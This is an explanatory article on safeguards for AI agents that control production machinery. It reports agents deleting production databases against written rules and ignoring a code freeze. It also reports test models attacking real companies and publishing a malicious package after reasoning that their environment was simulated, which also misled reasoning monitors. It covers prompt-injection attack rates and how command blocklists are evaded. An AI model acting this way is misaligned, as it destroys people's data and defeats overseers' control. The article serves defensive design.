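# Safety governors, sandboxes and interlocks for AI agents that control production machinery

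## How AI agents come to control machines

Safety governors, sandboxes and interlocks are safeguards placed between an AI agent and the machinery it operates. An agent here is a generative model, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT, that repeatedly receives a description of the situation, selects an action and gets the result, until it reaches a goal or someone stops it. Most agents work on software and documents, but in the last few years engineers have also connected them to physical equipment, from sputtering chambers that deposit thin films to particle accelerators. A wrong action on such equipment can break a tool, ruin a batch or injure somebody.

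The practical reason for using AI agents to control machines is that ordinary automation does only what a programmer foresaw. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers that work well within a range defined by experts. When conditions drift outside that range, an expert has to come to the control room, measure again and enter new settings. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes silent faults, in which a conveyor reports that it has moved a plate when it hasn't. In the paper's simulated factory, one arrangement of agents rerouted plates around the failed conveyor segment in all ten runs, although nobody had written a routine for that case.

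### A production cell from the bottom up

In a cell with one motor-driven machine, sensors measure shaft speed, temperature and whether the guard door is closed. Actuators such as motors, valves and heaters act on the machine and the process. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer, connects the two. It repeats a fixed cycle, often every few milliseconds, in which it reads the sensors, runs its program and sets the outputs. The program compares each measurement with a setpoint, the target value for a speed or temperature, and adjusts the actuator to reduce the difference, or error. The most common method is the PID controller, which responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and a prediction of future error. An operator monitors the machine and changes setpoints on a screen called the human-machine interface.

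Engineers call such equipment operational technology (OT), meaning computers and devices that monitor or drive physical processes, as opposed to business IT. They usually describe an OT plant with the Purdue model, which sorts its systems into levels. The version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner bodies, puts sensors and actuators at level 0, PLCs at level 1, and operator screens and line supervision at level 2. Level 3 holds the site-wide systems that schedule production and archive its data. Levels 4 and 5 are the office and business networks. Network designers put barriers between the levels so that an infected office laptop has no direct path to a motor.

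According to CISA, language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data that the plant exports, while the lower levels use predictive models trained for one job. That was a fair description of common practice in December 2025, but the experiments described below don't match it. In several of them, text from a language model becomes a value inside a PLC at level 1 with very little in between.

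Mistakes are also harder to recover from at the lower levels than in the environments where software agents developed. NIST, the US standards agency, notes in its 2023 guide to OT security that many industrial processes run continuously, that plants schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and that rebooting a component is usually not an acceptable fix. A coding agent that breaks something can restore the last version and try again, but a bent spindle has to be repaired or replaced.

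### Tools, servers and shells

A language model produces only text. It can plan a task for a robot cell, but as *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (2025) explains, it needs a standard mechanism to invoke the functions that carry out the plan. The software around the model provides this mechanism as tools, which are named operations with defined arguments that the agent can call. When the model's output contains a call, the software executes it and returns the result to the model. Every action therefore passes through ordinary code that people can inspect and change, and that can block the action. Most of the safeguards that follow depend on this separation between the model's request and its execution.

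The common standard for tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers the tools. The agent's side sends a `tools/list` request and receives each tool's name, a description, and a schema listing the arguments it accepts and their types. To use a tool, it sends a message naming the method `tools/call`, the tool and the arguments, in the format that Model Context Protocol (2026) published in July. The server translates the call into something the PLC understands, often OPC UA, an industrial standard that represents each machine variable as a "node" with its own address and also lets a client trigger whole operations.

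A plant owner who knows that a machine has a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server knows how messages reach the machine, but not which ones the server lets through. The MCP specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, and it recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. But the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles, and that many implementations leave out authentication entirely.

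What an agent can do with a tool depends on how narrowly the tool is defined. Köhle and colleagues gave each module of their factory its own server with operations such as `Insert(magazineId, location)`. Only the server holds the module's network address; the model receives a name, a description and a schema. Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, built three more general tools that read, write or adjust a variable at an address the model supplies. These tools work with any machine that supports OPC UA, but only what the PLC exposes and what the login allows limit what the agent can change.

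The shell gives the broadest access. It is the program in which a user types commands to an operating system to list files, install software, open a network connection or start another program. Anthropic's *Bash tool* gives a model access to a shell. Its main argument is the command, a single string of text, and the surrounding application runs whatever the string contains. "Arbitrary shell or machine access" means the ability to run any operating-system command, or to write any value to any device, without a fixed list of permitted operations.

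A shell also lets an agent get around the limits of its other tools. Hofmann and colleagues put the machine's network address and, where needed, its login details into the model's instructions. Their agent had no shell, but an agent with one on the same workstation could write a few lines of code to connect to the PLC directly, without using the three tools.

### Four degrees of involvement

"AI controls the machine" covers arrangements that have little in common, and it helps to separate four of them.

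In some systems, the model only advises a person. In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) describe an assistant they built for a small plant that sorts metal discs. At its lowest setting, the assistant produces text and calls no tools. When an engineer asks for blue discs, it answers that the plant has only chrome, red and black ones. Miceli and colleagues plan to give accelerator staff at Fermilab similar help with finding information and writing code.

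The model may write control code that a person installs. At its higher settings, the same disc-sorting assistant generates a PLC program, but the engineer must start the compilation and then confirm the transfer to the controller. Compilation catches syntax errors, but Kersting and Benndorf say that judging whether the cylinder pushes the right disc off the belt at the right moment takes tests on hardware or an expert's review.

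The model may change setpoints or recipes through tools. Hofmann and colleagues tested their system on a bench PLC, then moved it to a working spray-coating machine. When a user asked it aloud to start the process at 20% higher speed, the model raised the speed setting and started the run.

A model may also command devices directly, with no conventional control loop underneath. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), a language model set the power of two laboratory heaters to hold a target temperature and did about as well as a PID controller. Heaters suit such an experiment because temperature changes slowly. A language model that takes a second or more to answer is too slow to stabilize a motor whose controller acts every few milliseconds, so most agents that control fast machinery will do so by sending values to a PLC for some time yet.

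These categories only partly form a scale of increasing danger. A setpoint that the PLC confines to a tested range can do limited harm, but a generated PLC program may have removed that range, and a tired engineer may have approved it without noticing. The fault then stays in the controller until conditions trigger it, when the agent is no longer involved. The categories also overlap. On the coating machine, the agent starts an entire spraying sequence by writing a few words into one text variable, which looks like a change of setting but commands a robot to move.

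Vendors are also moving toward production use. In November, Siemens (2026) announced an agent that selects a robot gripper, adapts its design, simulates it and prepares it for manufacture. The company also announced a 3D-printing cell, which is under development at its Erlangen factory.

### One request, from model to motor

In the bench setup of Hofmann and colleagues, a Siemens PLC holds a variable called `motorspeed` at the address `ns=4;i=11`. Suppose an operator types "set machine speed to 100 RPM" into a similar system. The software sends the sentence to the model with the list of tools and a small dictionary of machine variables. The model returns a call, simplified here as `write("ns=4;i=11", 100)`.

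By this point, one safeguard, the use of narrow tools, has either taken effect or been left out. A narrow tool is an operation whose name and arguments leave little room for harm, such as `set_speed(rpm)` with a permitted range of 0 to 120. It applies the principle of least privilege, which means granting a program only the permissions its current task needs. If the model produced 1,000 instead of 100, the server behind such a tool would reject the call. The general `write` tool would accept the number, even for a different variable. The dictionary entry for `motorspeed` gives a name, an address and a data type, but no upper limit.

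The agent's own software should run in a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment that limits which files, networks and devices a program can reach. The sandbox has no noticeable effect on normal requests, but it makes the MCP server the only route to the PLC, so a script written by the agent cannot bypass the server.

If the plant's operators want human approval, this is a natural place for it. A screen shows the pending call, ideally with the current and new speeds side by side, and a person accepts or declines it before the agent's side sends anything.

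The call then reaches the governor, a component independent of the model that allows, limits or refuses each command before it reaches the machine. Unlike a schema, a governor can take account of the machine's state, such as positions, speeds, temperatures and whether guards are closed. For example, a speed of 100 RPM may be fine in production but wrong while someone is cleaning the rollers. The governor might also reduce a request for 150 RPM to 120, or spread the change over ten seconds. A careful governor follows default deny, which means it refuses any command that the plant has not expressly permitted or that it cannot check, such as a speed change when the speed sensor has stopped reporting.

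The server then writes 100 to the node. On its next cycle, the PLC program reads the number and passes it to the motor's drive, which raises the power until the measured speed matches. The result of the write goes back to the model, which composes a reply for the operator. That reply may be wrong, because a successful write means only that the PLC has stored the number. The silent fault can occur here too, since a shaft with a broken coupling will stand still even though the write succeeded.

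The interlock is the safeguard closest to the motor. It prevents an action while a dangerous condition holds. The standard example is a switch that removes power from the drive when the guard door opens. The switch never examines the command, so it works the same way whether the command came from a model or a person. On larger machines, a separate, certified safety controller takes over this function. Its only job is to bring the machine to a safe state, the condition in which that machine does no harm. A lathe is safe at a standstill, but a reactor that needs cooling must keep its pump running.

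According to NIST, the safety systems of chemical plants are often independent of ordinary process control, so that a failure in one leaves the other working. Engineers call a safeguard a protection layer when it can prevent an accident even if the other safeguards have failed. An instruction telling an AI agent to stay below 120 RPM is not a protection layer. Neither is a governor that runs on the same computer and under the same account as the agent, because whatever disables one may disable both.

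The bench trials give some idea of what these layers would have to deal with. Hofmann and colleagues put 50 commands to each of five models, and 235 of the 250 attempts came out right. Nine of the failures involved a sign error: told to reduce the speed by 10, OpenAI's GPT-5 raised it by 10. Another model ran its tools twice and added 40 where the command was 20. These models date from 2025 and newer ones presumably slip less often, but the type of error is instructive, because each was a well-formed call to a permitted tool on a permitted variable. A schema passes it. A sandbox has nothing to object to. A range check catches it only if the resulting speed is out of range, and a person at an approval screen catches it only by reading the sign. The layers put a bound on the damage from a wrong command, which is a more modest thing than making the command right. (One of the 15 failures was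 a model that asked for confirmation before acting. The scoring counted that as an error; on a production machine it may well have been the best answer of the lot.)

### Where safety meets security

Plant engineers distinguish between safety and security, which everyday English often treats as the same thing. Safety, as CISA defines it, is physical and means that the machine must not harm people or property. Security means protecting information and systems, in practice from attackers who want to read, alter or disable them. The two fields have separate professions, which think about risk differently. A safety engineer estimates how often a valve will stick, while a security engineer assumes that an attacker will look for the most critical valve.

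Attacks and accidents are hard to separate when an agent controls a machine, because the agent acts on text and text can come from anyone. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent mistakes for instructions. Suppose a line in a supplier's PDF or an old maintenance log states that the machine must run at full speed before restart. The agent reads the line while looking for something else and calls its speed tool. The PLC receives a valid write over an authorized connection, without anyone having stolen a password. It would receive the same write if the model had misread a document by accident, and a person with a hand in the rollers would be in the same danger.

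The difference between an error and an attack matters for a governor, though not for the door switch. A model that drops a minus sign does so more or less at random, whereas an attacker can search for a series of commands that each pass the governor's check but together do damage.

Security measures can also impair safety, which NIST considers unacceptable in operational technology (OT). Immediately disconnecting a suspect agent, for example, can be dangerous if the agent is halfway through cooling a furnace. Whoever designs the mechanism for blocking an agent therefore also has to decide what the machine does once the agent is blocked.

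## What has gone wrong when agents held broad access

The best-documented failures of agents with broad access happened on ordinary computers that controlled no machinery. They matter for machine control because a plant could easily give an agent the same kind of access, such as a login with more permissions than the job requires, or a test system from which it can reach a live one. In three of the cases below, someone had told the agent in writing not to do what it did.

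### A company's database, deleted in nine seconds

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic made the model but not the tool.

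The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and, without asking anyone, decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that programs use as a password, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he had no idea it could also delete production data. The agent used it to delete the volume with a single call, in nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they seemed to have been deleted too.

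The newest backup Crane could access was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company later recovered all the data. The lasting damage was therefore the outage and a great deal of emergency work.

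Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane says Railway offered no way to do this, so every token carried full authority. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, down to a token for one environment of one project, and says this one had account-wide access, the broadest available. But he concedes that the sign-up steps didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work needed. The lesson for a plant engineer is that even when a product supports least privilege, the person setting it up may still grant too much access.

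If the token had been limited to domains, Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands, would have rejected the agent's call. A delay would also have made the call harmless. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so customers could undo them, but the API carried them out at once. Railway (2026) has since given the API the same 48-hour hold. Limiting the token is the more basic fix, because a delay helps only with actions that can wait.

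When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. The list is poor evidence of a motive, since the model wrote it afterwards in reply to an angry question. It's better evidence that the rules were in the model's instructions, and Crane says they match Cursor's published wording and his own project's rules. He concludes that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system, because a model can be given a rule and still break it.

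Railway now prefers agents to connect through its own MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. A fixed set of tools rules out calls that aren't on the list, but an agent can still make the wrong call from the list. GPT-5 did this on the bench PLC when it raised a speed that the user had asked it to lower. Abdelwahab's claim that Railway's design makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue there is therefore too strong.

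### Freezes and plans that stopped nothing

A well-known case preceded PocketOS in July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a platform on which an agent builds and runs applications. Fortune (2025), relying on Lemkin's social media posts, reported that the agent changed the live system without permission and deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. A "code and action freeze" was in force, and Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent's later explanation was that it had "panicked" when its queries returned empty results.

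The agent could evidently still write to the live database during the freeze. If the freeze had switched the agent's login to read-only, the destructive command would have failed, however the model interpreted the empty query results. That October, Palmer (2025) announced that Replit would keep deleted databases for seven days so that users could recover them. This is the same remedy as Railway's, and it is sensible for data.

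Software limits can also be defective. Crane describes a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction but ran more commands. Cursor has a planning mode that is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves, and a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how the software enforced it. Crane was collecting grievances against a supplier, so his list isn't a neutral sample, but the acknowledged bug is a reason to test a governor with forbidden commands before relying on its settings.

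### The television series that an agent probably didn't delete

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The premiere was due on November 22.

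The story spread quickly in that form. Tom's Hardware ran it as *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, but included the reply of the broadcaster, TV4, that the cause was "the human factor". Four days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no involvement of AI. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that a backup had failed. The raw footage survives, but the editors have to cut the season again, and it will now air in 2027.

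TV4 was investigating a show it had commissioned, so its finding isn't fully independent. Still, a named executive describing an investigation is better evidence than unnamed sources, and the case doesn't belong on a list of agent failures unless new evidence emerges. Someone or something with permission to delete the only finished edit deleted it, and the backup didn't work. A write-protected master copy and a tested backup would have protected the edit equally well against an agent or a tired editor.

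### Security tests that reached real companies

The most serious cases come from Anthropic's own testing. Before releasing a model, the company uses capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well the model can break into computers. In each exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and must retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises involved in these cases. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test machines online.

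The task did not prescribe a method, and no prompt listed which systems were in scope. The models ran without the security filters that come with released versions, which is normal when measuring raw ability. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours without human input, and nobody watched the logs in real time.

Anthropic described four incidents in September, involving seven runs in all.

Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the seven runs. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company's web domain. When the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, it found the real company online and attacked that. It obtained credentials, got into a database with several hundred rows of production data, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs the model recognized in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it continued, assuming that a company it could reach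 from the exercise must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that if the internet was real, publishing the package would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then persuaded itself otherwise, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged.

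During an exercise, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 failed to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It tested at length whether its surroundings were real and theorized that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It later found that the machine it had entered was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

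In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task. Anthropic found the incident only in August, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts, and has studied it in less depth than the others. The failed abort deserves more attention than it has had, because an agent that runs a machine also needs a working way to abort its task, and the machine needs a safe state to go to when the agent does so.

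Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also thinks that a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. Its later experiments support this for Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often once researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5 was far less responsive to such clues. A sandbox that blocks internet access works the same for every model, however the model responds to a written scope.

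Isolation can also fail. The review that uncovered these incidents began after OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions there as well. The OpenAI case is more worrying for anyone who plans to rely on a sandbox alone to separate an agent from a furnace.

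### Anthropic's verdict on its models

In July, Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in how the model itself behaves). The models carried out their task with a false belief about where they were.

By September the company had changed its mind, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. After more analysis it named two faults in the models' conduct. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it's doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm.

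The main evidence comes from resampling. Researchers took the record of a run, went back to a chosen point, edited the evidence in front of the model and let it continue from there. Making it clearer that the surroundings were real led Mythos 5 to acknowledge possible harm more often, but it barely changed what the model did. Only unambiguous proof made it stand down. In another experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to judge the outputs real than the model had been during the run. So the model could read the signs well enough, and its reading got worse when it was deep in a task that the signs would have ended. (Anthropic also looked at the model's internal activity for signs that it privately doubted the simulation story. It found some, but calls them weak.)

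The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring after the same treatment. On most of the reruns it carried on with the attack.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no goal beyond the assigned task and no coordination with other agents. It considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to attack something. These are a company's conclusions about its own products, though they are unflattering. Anthropic has agreed to give the evaluation organization METR wide access for an independent investigation.

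In a simulated recreation of the capture-the-flag case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The 30% figure is hard to apply outside the laboratory because those two models acted only after stating, this time correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Still, a rate anywhere near that would be unacceptable in a component that can start a press.

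Anthropic tested whether its monitoring tools would have caught the incidents. Its live blocking monitors caught them reliably, but a set of monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to the same false conclusion as the model, that everything was simulated. A governor that relies on an agent's explanation can therefore repeat the agent's mistake. Comparing the command with a reading from the door switch avoids this problem, though it has others.

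The same thing could easily happen in a factory. Engineers often test control software against a simulated plant before they connect it to the real one. If someone tells an agent that it is controlling the simulator while the server's address still points to the real PLC, the agent may try things that nobody would try on a live machine. Better instructions wouldn't help, because the error is in what the agent has been told. The protection has to be on the machine's side, with the real PLC accepting nothing from an agent until a person has released the PLC for agent use.

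### Thirty incidents, or 188, or more

*Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reported in early October that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022. They include unauthorized deletions of files and databases, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker.

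Much of the difference may come from what each compiler counts as one incident. Anthropic counts its seven runs as four incidents. Mawson also reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. Counted individually, those cases would outnumber all the incidents in the Vienna database. Compilers also differ on what qualifies as an incident. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* includes researchers' demonstrations that an agent could do harm, but lists them separately from cases of actual harm.

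Counts like these can show that a type of failure has happened more than once, but they can't give a rate because nobody knows how many agents are in use or how many tasks they complete without trouble. A rising count might mean that agents are getting worse, or just that more companies use them and more journalists are looking for failures.

Anthropic's July review is unusual in giving the total number of runs as well as the number with intrusions, which was six out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The total covers runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, so the rate among runs with an open connection may well have been higher. The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach at first hadn't noticed anything, so without the review those intrusions might never have been recorded.

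Database entries also become outdated. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organization's incident monitor, records "significant data loss" at PocketOS, although Railway recovered the data. A database that added the Swedish television story on the day it broke would have recorded an incident that probably never happened. Other reports are still allegations, such as TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, about the coding agent Claude Code.

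Most entries include little about causes, a deeper weakness that more entries wouldn't fix. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing reporting processes don't collect enough information, such as the prompts an agent received, to explain what it did. A safety engineer learns more from one detailed account than from a count of incidents. The PocketOS case is instructive mainly because both parties published what they knew, including the command and the type of token.

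### Has an agent hurt anyone?

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a language-model agent damaging production machinery or injuring a person. Other kinds of automated systems have caused such harm. The AI Incident Database lists a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, and ordinary software was at fault in the Therac-25 radiation overdoses of the 1980s. The Triton malware later showed that attackers could reach a plant's safety controllers.

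This is only weak evidence that such agents are safe around machines. Few of them have had the chance to damage one, given that in late 2025 CISA still described language models as typically working on the office side of a plant. A factory also has little reason to publicize a broken spindle, and it might not know that an agent caused the damage. The agent's command would have looked like any other, and the maintenance team would have found a worn tool or blamed the operator.

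The causes of the software incidents mostly apply to machines too. The PocketOS agent found a powerful token in a stray file, and an engineer can just as easily leave a PLC's login details within an agent's reach. An agent can mistake a real robot for a simulated one, just as it can mistake a production database for a staging copy. A rule in a prompt is also no more binding when the agent's tool moves a cylinder than when it changes data.

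These remedies work poorly for physical machinery. Railway and Replit both responded with ways to undo a deletion, and even the Swedish editors still have their raw footage. A plant can protect its data similarly by keeping old recipes, restoring a PLC program or holding a change of settings for review. But a press stroke cannot be reversed 48 hours later, and neither can an injury to a hand under the press. Limits on movement, heat and pressure therefore have to act before a command takes effect.

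Railway's API accepted a deletion from anyone with a valid token, but a properly guarded press has a door switch that no token can override. A large furnace also takes longer to overheat than the nine seconds in which a database can be deleted. The software incidents therefore probably overstate the danger at a machine whose interlocks cover every harmful movement. They are a better guide to harm the interlocks don't prevent, such as a recipe that ruins a week of product while every guard is closed and every speed is in range.

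## The arguments for and against arbitrary shell and machine access

Incidents like these suggest that a generative model should never hold arbitrary shell or machine access. Five arguments support this rule, but they prove different things. The most rigorous-sounding one rests on a theorem in computer science and proves less than it seems to.

### Harms that nobody can list

Before a machine goes into service, engineers carry out a hazard analysis. They list what could go wrong, how bad it would be and which safeguard would stop it. For a tool like `set_speed(rpm)`, with a range of 0 to 120, the list is short enough for an engineer to check each case. The speed may be wrong for the product, it may change too fast for the drive, or it may change while someone is cleaning the rollers.

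Nobody can write that list for a shell, because a shell command can do anything its account can do, including things the account's owner doesn't know about. Crane didn't know his token for web domains could delete a database. An account on a plant workstation might be able to open the PLC programming software, read a colleague's saved login for the next production line, and edit the file that holds the alarm limits.

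The argument against shell access is strong at a plant that keeps its safety limits in software the agent can reach, and weak at a machine whose wiring makes it safe. A press can hurt someone in only so many ways, and if hard-wired interlocks cover all of them, a safety analysis can start from the machine and ignore the commands. But if the protection against overspeed is a PLC program that limits the motor to 120 RPM, an agent with a shell might rewrite that program. Interlocks also don't protect the product, so the analysis still has to consider commands that could damage it.

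### Forbidden commands and Rice's theorem

Leaving the agent its shell but blocking dangerous commands is an unreliable compromise, because a general-purpose programming language offers endless ways to write the same action. If a filter blocks `rm`, the command that deletes files, the agent can delete them with one line of Python instead. If the filter blocks the name of the Python function, a script can assemble the name from fragments. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, use a blocklist as a first screen for the programs their agent writes for a trapped-ion experiment, and they don't claim that it is complete.

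Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, seems to show that this practical difficulty can't be fully overcome. The theorem concerns what programs do, rather than how they are written. If some programs show a certain behavior and others don't, such as opening a particular valve, no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it will show that behavior.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will open a valve. If one existed, we could take any program P that has nothing to do with valves and write a new program that runs P and then opens the valve. The new program would open the valve only if P finished, so the checker's answer would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

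The theorem rules out only a checker that is never wrong and never undecided. A checker may still return "safe", "unsafe" or "can't tell" and refuse everything in the last group, which is called default deny. The theorem also doesn't apply to languages too simple for open-ended loops, so software can fully check a recipe of twenty steps with fixed durations. Nor does it limit a governor that inspects each command as it arrives, because such a governor doesn't need to predict behavior from a program's text. Wang and colleagues did meet the limit in practice, because no advance review can guarantee in general that a loop will end when a measurement decides how often it repeats.

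Rice's theorem is a good reason to distrust a filter that reads commands, but not a reason to deny an agent a shell inside a sandbox. The check should sit outside the program, at the point where its effects come out, because a finite list can be complete there. An operating system offers programs a few hundred basic services, and if it refuses the ones that open network connections, no script can open one, however it is written.

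### The confused deputy

The next argument comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the operating-system designer Norm Hardy. It describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's engineers had given a compiler permission to write in its own directory, which held both the compiler's usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user who had no permission to write to the billing file gave its name as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. Because the compiler did have permission, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

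Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from both the user and the company, with no way to keep the two apart. Checking for the billing file's name would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user can give the compiler a capability for their own output file, but not for the billing file, because they don't have one.

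An agent that reads a supplier's manual while holding the operator's authority over a PLC can be tricked into misusing that authority, like the compiler in the original confused deputy problem. The agent is more vulnerable because any sentence it reads might mislead it, not just a file name. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Database programmers largely solved a similar problem by separating instructions from data, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no such separation built in. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker may get direct use of whatever tools the model has. If the model has a shell on a control workstation, the attacker may be able to run any command the model could.

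David C also relays a rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, this means an agent that has read a supplier's PDF could do nothing to the machine, because the supplier has no access to it. A plant could relax the rule by letting the reading agent return only a proposed speed within a fixed range. A malicious PDF could then cause the agent to propose the wrong speed, but not to rewrite the guard limits.

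The best models have become better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time, ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. Its successor Claude Opus 5, described in Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card*, did far better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts on a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and never succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

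Zero out of 129 is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, it would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, and real attackers choose their attacks. A plant may also not be running the best model. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* that computers with direct access to instruments are usually on isolated networks, where the only options may be an institution's own service or a self-hosted model.

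### Rare errors at 2,000 writes a day

No attacker is needed for the arithmetic of ordinary mistakes. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 values a day to a machine and one write in 10,000 is harmful. The expected number of harmful writes is 2,000 × 0.0001 = 0.2 a day, or one every five days. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. The rate is an assumption for illustration, since nobody has published a measured one for production machinery. Here is how the result changes with it:

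| Harmful writes | Expected per day | Chance of at least one in a day | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 18% | 5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 2% | 50 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 500 days |

Errors probably aren't independent. An agent that has misread a unit will misread it again in the next call. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of harmful writes, which stays at 0.2 a day, but it changes how they are spread across days. If they always came in bursts of ten, only about 2% of days would have any, but those days would have at least ten. Attacks on Opus 4.5 weren't independent either. At 4.7% per attempt, a hundred independent attacks would succeed at least once in over 99% of cases, but the measured rate was 63%. Evidently, attacks are much less likely to succeed in some situations than in others.

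Better models move a plant down the table, but confirming the move takes a long time. To be 95% confident that fewer than one write in a million causes harm, an engineer would need about three million consecutive harmless writes. At 2,000 writes a day, that takes just over four years, and the vendor will have replaced the model several times by then.

This argument also counts against narrow tools, because an agent can choose a wrong speed from a permitted range. It bears on shells because an agent's access determines how many of its errors are harmful. A separate governor that stops 99 of every 100 harmful writes would reduce those reaching the machine from one every five days to one every 500 days, provided the writes it misses are unrelated to the model's blind spots. A second copy of the same model would make a poor governor because it would share those blind spots.

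### Refusing in words and acting anyway

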